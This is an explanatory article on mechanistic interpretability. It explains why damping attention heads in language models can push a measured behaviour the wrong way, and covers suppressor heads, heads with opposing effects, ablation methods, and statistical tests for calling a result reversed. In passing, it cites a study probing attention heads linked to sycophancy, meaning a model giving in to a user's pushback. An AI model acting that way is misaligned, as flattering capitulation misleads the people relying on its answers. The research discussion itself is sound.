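# Reversed Results in Mechanistic Interpretability: When Damping a Component Moves Behaviour the Wrong Way

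## What damping a head measures, and when the result counts as reversed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. In much of the work on language models, researchers first look for parts that seem linked to a behaviour, such as hedging an answer or picking the right name in a sentence. Then they weaken ("damp") those parts while the model runs and check whether the behaviour weakens too. If it does, the parts probably help produce the behaviour.

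Damping an attention head sometimes moves a behaviour in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to shift habits such as hedging in two small language models by turning down the attention heads most associated with them. None of the five variants gave a clean success, and two are marked "wrong direction" in the results table. Results like this are easy to misread, partly because a direction is only wrong relative to a prediction. That prediction comes from simple arithmetic on how a language model adds up its answer.

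### How the parts of a model add up to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer then adds to it through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time.

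Nothing else happens to the stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, at any depth it is simply the sum of the embedding and every output so far. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and each adds its own vector, so it makes sense to talk about one head's contribution. If $e$ is the embedding, $h_i$ the output of head $i$ and $m_l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$, the final state is

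$$z = e + \sum_i h_i + \sum_l m_l$$

To turn $z$ into a prediction, the model rescales it (normalisation) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called the logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

A readout reduces the behaviour to one number. In the classic case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The readout was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the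 time.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Mary" because the logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream. A component that adds 1 to the logit difference does so regardless of what the other components are doing. But adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

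Many behaviours can't be reduced to a choice between two tokens. Sadasivan, for example, had a second language model grade whole answers about cooking from 1 to 5 on qualities such as appropriate hedging, and counted a 4 or better as a pass. A grade like that has no direction in the residual stream, so the arithmetic below can't predict how much damping a head will change it, and at best we can predict whether it will rise or fall.

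### How a head comes to be linked to a behaviour

For each position, a head assigns attention weights to the tokens it can read from. These weights are easy to plot, but they show only where the head reads. In the Mary-and-John sentences, the heads that Wang and colleagues found copying the right name into the output gave that name 0.59 of their attention on average. Elhage and colleagues show that what a head then adds to the residual stream depends on a separate pair of matrices. A head can therefore attend to the right answer and still lower its logit, as two heads in GPT-2 small do.

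A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict from a head's output whether the behaviour will occur. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used linear probes to identify heads related to sycophancy (giving in to a user's pushback), then reported that these heads concentrate their attention on the later part of the dialogue. An accurate probe shows that the head's output contains information about the behaviour. It doesn't show whether any later layer uses that information, or whether using it makes the behaviour more or less likely.

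Correlation, which compares a head's activity between cases where the behaviour occurs and cases where it doesn't, is looser still. All four variants with a damping result used the size of that difference. Sadasivan averaged the magnitude of each head's activation over correct responses and over wrong ones, then ranked the heads by the absolute gap. The absolute value drops the sign, so a head can top the list because it is more active in correct responses or because it is less active in them. Either way, the ranking doesn't show how the head's output affects the score. Researchers can also correlate across models instead of prompts. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) did this with small transformers, where ablating one of the head types in question improved accuracy.

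Direct logit attribution is more exact. The researcher projects the vector a head adds to the stream onto the answer's direction, which gives the head's direct contribution to the logit difference as a signed value in logits. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this method as a measure of a component's direct effect on the output.

All four methods use numbers from a run without intervention. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) likewise class attention maps as observational and ablation as causal. Direct logit attribution is a bit of an odd case. It doesn't change the model, but it does measure a narrow causal effect, namely how much the readout would lose if the head's vector were removed from the final sum and everything else stayed the same.

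Researchers can also select heads by intervention, for example by ablating each head in turn and keeping those with large effects. They then know the sign of each head's individual effect before they damp the set.

### Ablation and damping

To ablate a head is to replace its output entirely, and the main choice is what to put in its place.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) does this at every position except the first, which holds a beginning-of-text marker that heads may attend to when no other token gives a strong signal. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing the head also removes that constant.

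Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that the replacement preserves the information that a name should come next but not which name.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a different prompt. The rest of the model therefore receives a real output of that head, but the method adds noise. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model with activations from 15 alternative prompts. On average this removed the layer's direct contribution as intended, but the effect varied a lot from one replacement to the next.

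A head's output is the sum of its mean and its deviation from that mean on the current prompt, $h = \mu + (h - \mu)$. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the deviation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025).

Damping is the same operation with a dial on it. Toward zero, the head's output becomes

$$h \to \alpha h$$

and toward the mean it becomes

$$h \to \mu + \alpha(h - \mu)$$

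with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 0$ the result is a full ablation. Sadasivan damped toward zero. The scaling took place just before the matrix that projects the heads' results into the residual stream, but that projection is linear, so the effect is the same as scaling each head's contribution afterwards. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, use a wider version of the same idea. They learn a multiplier for each activation vector, and it can also exceed 1, which amplifies the vector, or go negative, which flips it.

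### What the change should be

Take the logit difference as the readout and call it $D$. Let $u$ be the answer direction, meaning the unembedding vector of the right answer minus that of the wrong one (with the fixed weights of the normalisation step folded in). Let $\sigma$ be the number by which normalisation divides the final state. McGrath and colleagues show that the logits are linear in the components' outputs so long as $\sigma$ stays fixed. The readout then splits into one term per component:

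$$D = \frac{u \cdot z}{\sigma} = \sum_i c_i + \text{(embedding and MLP terms)}, \qquad c_i = \frac{u \cdot h_i}{\sigma}$$

Each $c_i$ is the head's direct logit attribution. Now damp one head toward zero. Its term goes from $c$ to $\alpha c$ and, if nothing else moves, the readout changes by

$$\Delta D = \alpha c - c = -(1 - \alpha)\,c$$

If a head contributes $c = 0.8$ logits to the readout, damping it to half strength ($\alpha = 0.5$) should lower the readout by 0.4 logits. The predicted drop for a set of heads is the sum of the drops predicted for each head.

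Damping toward the mean shrinks only the head's deviation from its average output, so $c - c_\mu$ replaces $c$ in the prediction, where $c_\mu$ is what the average output contributes. If 0.5 of the 0.8 comes from the average, the predicted change is −0.15. When a behaviour has a fixed pair of answers, such as "yes" and "no", and the researcher computes the mean on the same prompts used for scoring, the deviations average out to zero. The predicted change in the average readout is then also zero, apart from small differences in $\sigma$, so the researcher could learn very little about the head from a flat result.

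The prediction covers only what McGrath and colleagues call the direct effect, which is the change in the readout when every other component keeps its original output. A damping experiment measures the total effect. Later heads and MLP layers read the altered stream and may write something different, and $\sigma$ can shift as well, so the observed change is $-(1-\alpha)c$ plus the effect of these other changes. If damping the head with $c = 0.8$ to half strength changes the readout by +0.1, where the formula predicts −0.4, the other changes contributed +0.5.

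Gentler damping doesn't fix this, because it shrinks the direct effect and the response of later components by about the same proportion. To include that response, the estimate has to use the gradient of the readout with respect to the head's output, which follows small changes through every later layer. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared a gradient-based estimate of this kind, attribution patching, with actually replacing single heads in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, and their effect sizes correlated at 0.983, but their rank orders correlated at only 0.60. A few strong heads probably account for the high correlation, and the order among the many weak ones is probably unreliable. So even the predicted sign deserves limited trust for a head with a small $c$.

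### When a result counts as reversed

Suppose a researcher predicts −0.4, and damping random sets of heads of the same size moves the readout by anything from −0.15 to +0.15. These invented outcomes show how the verdicts fall:

| Observed change | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −0.35 | −0.45 to −0.25 | As predicted |
| +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.12 | Null result |
| +0.09 | +0.03 to +0.15 | Null result: the effect is real, but random heads do as much |
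| +0.30 | +0.18 to +0.42 | Reversed result |

A reversed result has to pass two tests. Its interval must lie entirely on the opposite side of zero from the prediction, and the effect must fall outside the range produced by damping random heads. People are most likely to misjudge results that pass only the first test. With enough prompts, almost any intervention has an effect distinguishable from zero, because removing any part of a working model tends to change its behaviour.

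The effect of zeroing random heads varies by task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, fell by 40.6 points. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by 5.99 points, with a standard deviation of 5.82. On a plain arithmetic task, zeroing random heads changed the score by only +0.93, with a standard deviation of 3.90. A six-point drop on GSM8K would be unremarkable even with a narrow confidence interval, because zeroing random heads lowers the score by about as much.

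One random draw isn't enough either. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested every head in Llama 3 8B Instruct, more than 1,000 in total, for its effect on whether the model produces a word it has been told to avoid. Most had almost no effect, and a few moved the readout by up to 4 logits in one direction or the other. A few random draws will usually miss these extreme heads and make the ordinary range look narrower than it is. If the selected heads are no different from random ones, the chance that their effect is further in a given direction than that of all $n$ random sets is $1/(n+1)$, so it takes 19 random sets to reduce that chance to 5%. The random sets should also match the selected one in number of heads, in $\alpha$ and preferably in layer.

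Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, follow this standard in a study of sign errors in mathematics. They compare every effect with matched random and negative controls, "never against zero", and support each verdict with a bootstrap interval, which they get by resampling their cases. They also fixed their predictions and pass marks before scoring the held-out data, and report that 23 of 29 checks passed. Fixing predictions early matters a great deal for reversals, because researchers who haven't written down the expected direction can report almost any movement as either a success or a surprise.

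A failed replication differs from a reversed result because it involves two experiments that disagree. In Sadasivan's table, the experiment's only apparent positive came from a variant that damped heads linked to humility in the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. A rerun with the same setup and a new random seed moved the score in the "wrong direction". Together, the two runs mostly show that the measurement is unstable.

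By the two tests above, the two "wrong direction" entries are only candidate reversals. Sadasivan reports them in words, with no interval and no random heads for comparison. Because the ranking had no sign, "wrong" presumably means contrary to the aim of the experiment. The entry for humility in Gemma 4 E2B reads "frozen", which looks like a null result on the behaviour, but the quality of the content fell by 7 points, so the damping clearly affected the model without moving the intended score.

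A result that passes both tests has four rival explanations. The damped heads may be suppressors, whose own output lowers the readout, so damping them raises it. The selected set may include both heads that support the behaviour and heads that oppose it, like the "writers" and "cancellers" in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), and damping may remove more of the opposing heads' contribution. Later parts of the model may overcompensate, adding back more than the damping removed. Finally, the intervention or the metric may have produced the reversal, regardless of what the heads do in normal use.

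## First explanation: the damped heads suppress the behaviour

The simplest explanation is that the researcher thought the heads promoted the behaviour when they actually suppress it. If a head's direct contribution to the readout is negative, damping the head raises the readout. This can happen without any other part of the model responding and without any error in the experiment. The method that selected the heads didn't reveal the sign of their contribution.

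Researchers have found heads that suppress a behaviour, and one of them is among the best understood heads in any language model.

### Two heads that write against the right name

The classic suppressors come from the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find which heads affect the answer directly, without going through other heads. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then inserted one head's output from the second run into the first. Every other head kept its original output, so only the MLPs and the normalisation steps could respond. Any change in the logit difference therefore came from that head's own output and the MLPs' response to it.

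This replacement caused a large drop for three heads in layers 9 and 10, the "name movers", which copy the right name into the output. It caused a large rise for two others, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, which Wang and colleagues called "negative name movers".

Both kinds of head attend to names, but the name movers raise the logit of the name they attend to, while the two negative name movers lower it. To measure this, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal state at a name, passed it through a head's output matrices as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the top five logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they flipped the sign of the matrices and ran the same check. The name was then in the top five 98% of the time, against 12% for an average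 head.

Removing the negative name movers gives the kind of result this explanation predicts. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all but 26 of the model's heads. When they also ablated both negative name movers, the logit difference was 4.07. Restoring L10H7 alone lowered it to 3.13, and restoring L11H10 alone lowered it to 3.27. Ablating L10H7 would therefore surprise someone who had seen it attend to "Mary" and concluded that it helps the model output "Mary".

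Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces heads that work against the right answer because these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which lowers the loss when a prediction is wrong. They also noticed that the negative name movers push against the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, where there are no names or givers, so the heads' function probably isn't specific to this task.

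### Copy suppression, step by step

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what L10H7 does on ordinary text, using OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They found one main mechanism.

Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next token, because words that appear once tend to appear again. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the "love" in the prompt. Its output to the residual stream then lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

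They tested the last two steps on the head's weights, without any particular text. For the writing step, they computed how the head changes every logit in the vocabulary when it attends to a single token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. For the attention step, they fed the head a prediction of one token and compared how strongly it would attend to every token in the vocabulary. In 95.72% of cases, the head attended most strongly to the predicted token.

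GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so that second result could arise simply because the head matches similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test, replacing the vector that represents a token as a prediction with the one that represents it as input. The match was much weaker. L10H7 responds to a token that the model is about to predict, rather than to a token that is merely present.

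The mechanism also appears in real text. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of cases where the head had the greatest effect, which together accounted for half of its benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if a single token was already among the model's top ten predictions, was one of the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% qualified. In a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, for instance, the head lowers the logit of another "Adobe" just before "passwords".

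### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues got their main figure, 76.9%, by deleting everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measuring how much the model's predictions changed.

A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to. From each vector they kept only the part that pushes down that same token's logit, and they did this only for the 5% of tokens in the prompt that the model was predicting most strongly. Averages replaced everything else. They then compared the result with mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect:

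$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

$D$ is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the head did nothing but copy suppression, the numerator would be 0 and the score 100%.

The exact number depends a lot on the measure. It is 82% when measured by the head's net effect on the model's loss (its prediction error), but 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss on each token. A stricter test, in which the head's attention could depend only on how strongly the model predicts each token, recovered 25%, or 61% with a fitted correction for every token and an allowance for related word forms. Parts of the same procedure also recovered more than half of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers, though L10H7 scored highest. The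 evidence that L10H7 is mainly a copy suppressor looks strong, but the 76.9% figure shouldn't count for much on its own.

Copy suppression also explains the puzzle in the Mary-and-John task. The right answer there is a name that already appears in the prompt, so a head that suppresses copied tokens in general also suppresses the right answer. On ordinary text the head helps on average, but McDougall and colleagues found that it hurts on almost as many tokens as it helps. It also makes the model's predictions less confident, whereas most heads make them more confident. This fits the hedging idea, although the researchers point out that it could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

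### Why a suppressor looks like a driver

A copy suppressor acts only once the model starts to predict a copied token, so it is most active when the behaviour it suppresses is most likely.

McDougall and colleagues showed this dependence in two ways. They first replaced the name movers' signal to the negative name movers with one from sentences about unrelated names. The negative name movers then attended almost equally to the right and wrong names, with a gap of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The researchers also added scaled copies of a name mover's output to the two heads' input. Larger copies made the heads attend more to the right name.

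A toy model shows what this does to a correlation. Let $s$ be the push that earlier layers give to a behaviour, and suppose a suppressor cancels a fixed fraction $k$ of it. The head's activity is $a = ks$, and the readout is

$$D = s - a = (1-k)s$$

With $k = 0.25$, three prompts might look like this:

| Push from earlier layers | Head's activity | Readout | Readout with the head at half strength |
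|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |

The head's activity and the readout rise together, with a correlation of 1, which suggests that the head increases the readout. But damping the head raises the readout on every prompt, so the head suppresses it.

Real heads also vary for reasons unrelated to $s$. If $a = ks + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent of $s$, then

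$$\text{Cov}(a, D) = k(1-k)\,\text{Var}(s) - \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The correlation stays positive as long as the first term is larger. With $k = 0.25$, the head's unrelated variation must stay below about 19% of the variance in $s$. If every prompt pushed equally hard for the behaviour, the first term would vanish and the correlation would be negative, correctly identifying the head as a suppressor. Prompts chosen to differ widely in how hard they push for the behaviour are therefore the most likely to make a suppressor look like a driver.

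Attention weights and activation sizes also don't distinguish suppressors from heads that promote the behaviour. A probe can fail in the same way, because a suppressor's output is a good predictor of whether the behaviour will occur. Direct logit attribution does distinguish them, because it gives a suppressor's contribution with its sign, as $-a$. Sadasivan's ranking by absolute differences in activation could easily have included suppressors, though nothing in the results shows that it did.

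### The sign depends on the readout

A suppressor always suppresses something specific, and suppressing one answer can help another. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a clear case in Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints from throughout training. They used the same kind of sentence, in which "Mary" is the correct answer and "John", which appears twice, is the wrong one.

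In the 160-million-parameter model, head L8H9 directs 0.934 of its attention from the final position to the second "John", and its output lowers the logit of "John". The readout is again the logit difference, so pushing "John" down raises it. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output with its average, the logit difference fell from 3.790 to about 1.13. They found similar heads in two larger models:

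| Model | Head | Attention to the second mention | Drop in logit difference | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.934 | 2.66 | 0.78 |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.336 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.527 | 1.59 | 0.99 |

They picked each head because replacing it caused the largest drop, so the drops may be slightly overstated. They did not use the attention and output measurements to choose the heads.

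L8H9 and L10H7 both attend to a name and write against it. L10H7 writes against the right name and lowers the logit difference, while L8H9 writes against the wrong name and raises it. If the readout were only the logit of the wrong name, "John", L8H9 would be a suppressor and damping it would raise the score. So knowing that a head "suppresses names" isn't enough to predict which way damping it should move a given readout.

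The training history is stronger evidence against this explanation. At step 2,000 the 160M model preferred the wrong name, with a logit difference of −0.753, and L8H9 gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later that share was 84.9% and the model was recovering. Dahiya and Blondin then copied only L8H9's fully trained weights into the step-2,000 model. The logit difference rose to +0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value, whereas adding a suppressor should have lowered it.

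The sign of an effect can also change during training, so a prediction based on one checkpoint may have the wrong sign at another. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second mention across several early layers, the logit difference rose by 0.953 at step 2,000 and fell by 4.123 at the end of training.

### Suppression in larger models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so these findings may not carry over to larger models. The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports copy suppressors in models as large as Pythia-6B and in Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also reports that copy suppressors are weaker as models get larger, and that the mechanism behind the Mary-and-John task doesn't generalise to larger models. Copy suppression therefore seems to be common, though heads as strong as L10H7 may not be.

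Researchers can easily misread a suppressor's function. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues studied prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", where GPT-2 usually repeats the false answer. When they increased the attention from heads L10H7 and L11H10 to the false answer, the model gave the true answer far more often. They suggested that such heads support factual answers by suppressing the copying of false statements.

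Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. GPT-2 normally gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. When the researchers multiplied the attention by 10, the count rose to 5,274. When they multiplied it by 0, which damps it completely, the count fell to 65. Boosting random heads in the same layers by similar amounts mostly left the false answers in place.

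Then they changed the statement in the prompt from false to true. As they boosted the heads more, correct answers became steadily rarer, falling below 70% at a factor of 10 in GPT-2 and also in Pythia-6.9B, where they boosted a different set of heads. If the heads targeted falsehoods, boosting them should have made little difference. The heads suppress whatever the prompt has just stated, true or false, so "truth-promoting head" is a poor label. A researcher who relied on it would predict the wrong sign for the effect on prompts containing true statements.

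Their results also suggest that little of GPT-2's improvement came from recalling facts. With the boost at 10, it gave the true answer 71% of the time when that answer appeared inside the subject of the sentence, and only 23% of the time when it didn't. Once the heads had pushed down the false answer, the true one was often there in the subject for the model to copy.

In Pythia-6.9B, two heads favoured the false answer for some topics and the true answer for others. Their average contribution over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have dismissed them.

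The evidence from Llama 3 8B Instruct is broader but less detailed. In its forbidden-word tests, *Don't Think of the White Bear* classed 29.7% of heads as suppressing the word, 26.7% as amplifying it and 43.7% as neutral. Most effects were close to zero, so many of the suppressing and amplifying heads must be weak. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13 of 32, and the strongest amplifiers were around layers 12 to 17.

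These percentages make it plausible that a set of heads linked to a behaviour will include some that oppose it. But disabling a head measures its total effect, both direct and indirect. A head in layer 10 has more than 20 layers after it, and may lower the forbidden word's probability by changing what those layers do, without suppressing the word directly. The prompts were also built from templates, and the researchers measured the word's probability without checking whether the model went on to write it.

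### Why a reversal doesn't identify a suppressor

The same difference between total and direct effects limits what any reversed result can show. A rise in the readout is equally consistent with the damped heads suppressing the behaviour, with other components overcompensating for the damping, and with a few of the damped heads cancelling the effects of the rest.

Besides the reversal, three findings support the claim that L10H7 suppresses the behaviour. Path patching isolated its direct effect, its weights show that it writes against the tokens it attends to, and the same mechanism appears in ordinary text. But its direct contribution to the logit difference became positive when Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers.

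Damping a real suppressor can also produce little reversal. L10H7 and L11H10 respond to the same predicted token, so when L10H7 is missing, the prediction reaches L11H10 at greater strength and L11H10 suppresses it more. Damping only L10H7 would then understate how much it normally suppresses the prediction.

The suppressor explanation predicts the size of the change as well as its direction, so a reversal alone tests only part of it. If a set of heads contributes −0.6 logits in total and nothing else responds, damping them to half strength should raise the readout by 0.3. A measured rise of 0.3 would fit well, while a rise of 0.9 would mean that suppression by those heads accounts for only a third of the change. If the readout rose even though the heads' direct contribution was positive, that would rule out this explanation as the main cause.

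## Second explanation: the selected heads pull in both directions

Researchers usually damp multiple heads at once. The readout can rise even if most of these heads support the behaviour, as long as the few that oppose it have a larger combined effect.

Suppose the supporting heads in a set contribute $P$ logits to the readout in total and the opposing heads contribute $-N$. If nothing else in the model responds, damping the whole set changes the readout by

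$$\Delta D = -(1-\alpha)(P - N)$$

The experiment therefore measures only the difference between $P$ and $N$. With $P = 2.0$ and $N = 1.9$, damping the set to half strength lowers the readout by 0.05 logits, which would usually be read as a null result. With $N = 2.4$, the readout rises by 0.2. In both cases the set contains heads with large effects on the behaviour, but those effects mostly cancel in the measured result.

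### How opposing heads get into the set

Probe accuracy measures how well a head's output predicts a behaviour, not whether the head increases or decreases it, so ranking heads by accuracy can select both kinds. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) looked for heads to intervene on by training a truthfulness probe on each head's output, and the best single head reached 83.3% accuracy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* treats the 32 heads in Gemma-3 with the most accurate probes as sycophancy-related, but some of them could easily reduce sycophancy.

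A probe's label can also be misleading. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, selected sets of five heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on these heads identified the type of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. One of the heads mattered for sums with clock times, so Quirke copied its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the probability of the addition problem's answer, but a control copy from a prompt with the same operation raised that probability slightly more. The head seems to carry general context from the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

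Attention weights don't have a sign either, so they are safer for shortlisting heads than for making the final selection. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranks 784 heads by how much they attend to the right value, then mean-ablates the top 32 one at a time. It selects eight of these for the final panel, using a lower confidence bound on each head's effect.

Ablating a single head shows whether it strengthens or weakens the behaviour, but researchers often discard this information by ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model that carry out a task, keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores. This is reasonable for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance, but it's a poor basis for predicting that removing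 those parts will weaken the behaviour.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, points out that many studies mix these two aims by selecting components with any strong effect, then scoring them as if all of them should help. *MIB* therefore uses separate metrics, one that rewards finding helpful components and one that rewards matching the full model's behaviour. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that the second metric builds the circuit from absolute scores, so a method that correctly finds a harmful component must include it and then scores lower because the circuit performs worse.

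Some methods keep the sign of each head's effect. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) gives heads signed causal scores and finds some whose average activation lowers the probability of the correct token. Interventions with the most negative heads often left performance below the baseline.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) shows that selecting heads by absolute effect can pick out heads with opposing effects in a larger model, Gemma-2 9B. The prompts gave examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asked for 3+3, where the pattern calls for 7. The researchers kept heads whose effect exceeded 2% in either direction. Some of these heads together add one to the ordinary sum. Four others, in the last two layers, together push the model back toward the ordinary sum. Three of these four suppress other answers, while the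 fourth promotes them.

The same researchers then searched for heads they had missed. When they added six of these, the selected heads recovered 89% of the model's performance, up from 78%. Adding a seventh lowered this to 82%.

### Writers and cancellers

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, in which Han-yu Wang studied heads linked to function vectors. A function vector is an activation that combines the outputs of several heads and carries information about a task. For example, inserting the antonym function vector can make a model produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt. Wang tested whether all the heads that respond to a task's examples help the model answer correctly.

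Each prompt shows four labelled pairs of digits and asks for the label of a fifth, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The answer is A, because the hidden rule gives the label A to pairs that sum to more than 7. In the "hierarchical" task, the rule is one of four such comparisons. In the "modular" task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Han-yu Wang ran both tasks on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, which makes six settings. The readout is the logit difference between the right label and the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

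Han-yu Wang computed each head's direct logit attribution on 192 prompts and subtracted the head's average attribution when the labels in the examples were shuffled. The difference is the part of the attribution that depends on the labels. The shortlist combined the heads where this part was statistically significant with the 20 to 27 heads that had the largest absolute attribution. This gave 20 to 30 candidates per setting, which could have positive or negative attribution.

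To find the sign of each head's effect, Han-yu Wang made 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but different rules behind the examples. Wang then intervened on each head's direct route to the answer and measured the fraction of the readout's change between the two prompts that the head reproduced. Among heads with a significant effect, Wang labelled those that moved the readout at least 5% of the way toward the right outcome "writers" and those that moved it at least 5% the other way "cancellers". Across the six settings there were 54 writer roles and 27 canceller roles, and a head could have a role in both tasks.

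Han-yu Wang then fixed these roles and zero-ablated each group on 500 new prompts per setting:

| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
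| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised the readout in every setting and increased accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The smallest gain, 12 more correct answers out of 500, could be noise on its own, but gains in all six settings are harder to attribute to chance.

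The accuracy result is weaker under mean ablation, where the change ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. Replacing the writers with their averages even raised accuracy on the modular task in all three models, although the readout fell. The signs of the readout shifts were more consistent, and removing the cancellers still raised the readout in all six settings, by 0.09 to 0.29 nats.

The cancellers also respond to what is in the prompt, like the copy suppressors in GPT-2 small, rather than only adding a fixed bias toward the wrong label. In the 410M model, head L11H4 has the most negative direct attribution of any canceller on both tasks, and almost all of it comes from the labels in the examples. When Han-yu Wang kept the head's attention weights fixed but shuffled what it read from each position, its negative attribution fell by 82% on the hierarchical task and 52% on the modular task.

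These numbers may not generalise far. The models are small and barely manage the tasks, with baseline accuracy of 55% to 61% where chance is 50%. Because there are only two possible answers, a head that suppresses the right label also favours the wrong one. A "canceller" could therefore be a head that applies a different rule to the same examples, rather than one that opposes the writers' output.

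Ablation can also damage a model generally. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.412 nats on a copying task for five heads, compared with 0.029 for random heads. The effect on an unrelated task was smaller, but general disruption could still account for part of the 0.412. It could also account for part of the drop after removing the writers, but it's a less natural explanation for the rise after removing the cancellers, because damage usually makes a model worse.

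### How the choice of heads decides the result

In the hierarchical task on the 410M model, the effects of the two groups of heads cancel almost exactly. Removing the eight writers lowers the readout by 0.25 nats, and removing the six cancellers raises it by 0.29 nats. Removing all fourteen heads changes it by +0.002 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.07.

Now suppose a researcher wants to show that this model relies on its "task heads" and predicts that removing them will lower the readout. The result depends on which heads made the list. In the two estimated rows below, each head has an equal share of its group's effect and the effects add up:

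| Heads removed | Change in readout | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 8 writers | −0.25 | As predicted |
| 8 writers, 3 cancellers | about −0.10 (estimate) | As predicted, but weak |
| 8 writers, 6 cancellers | 0.00 | Null result |
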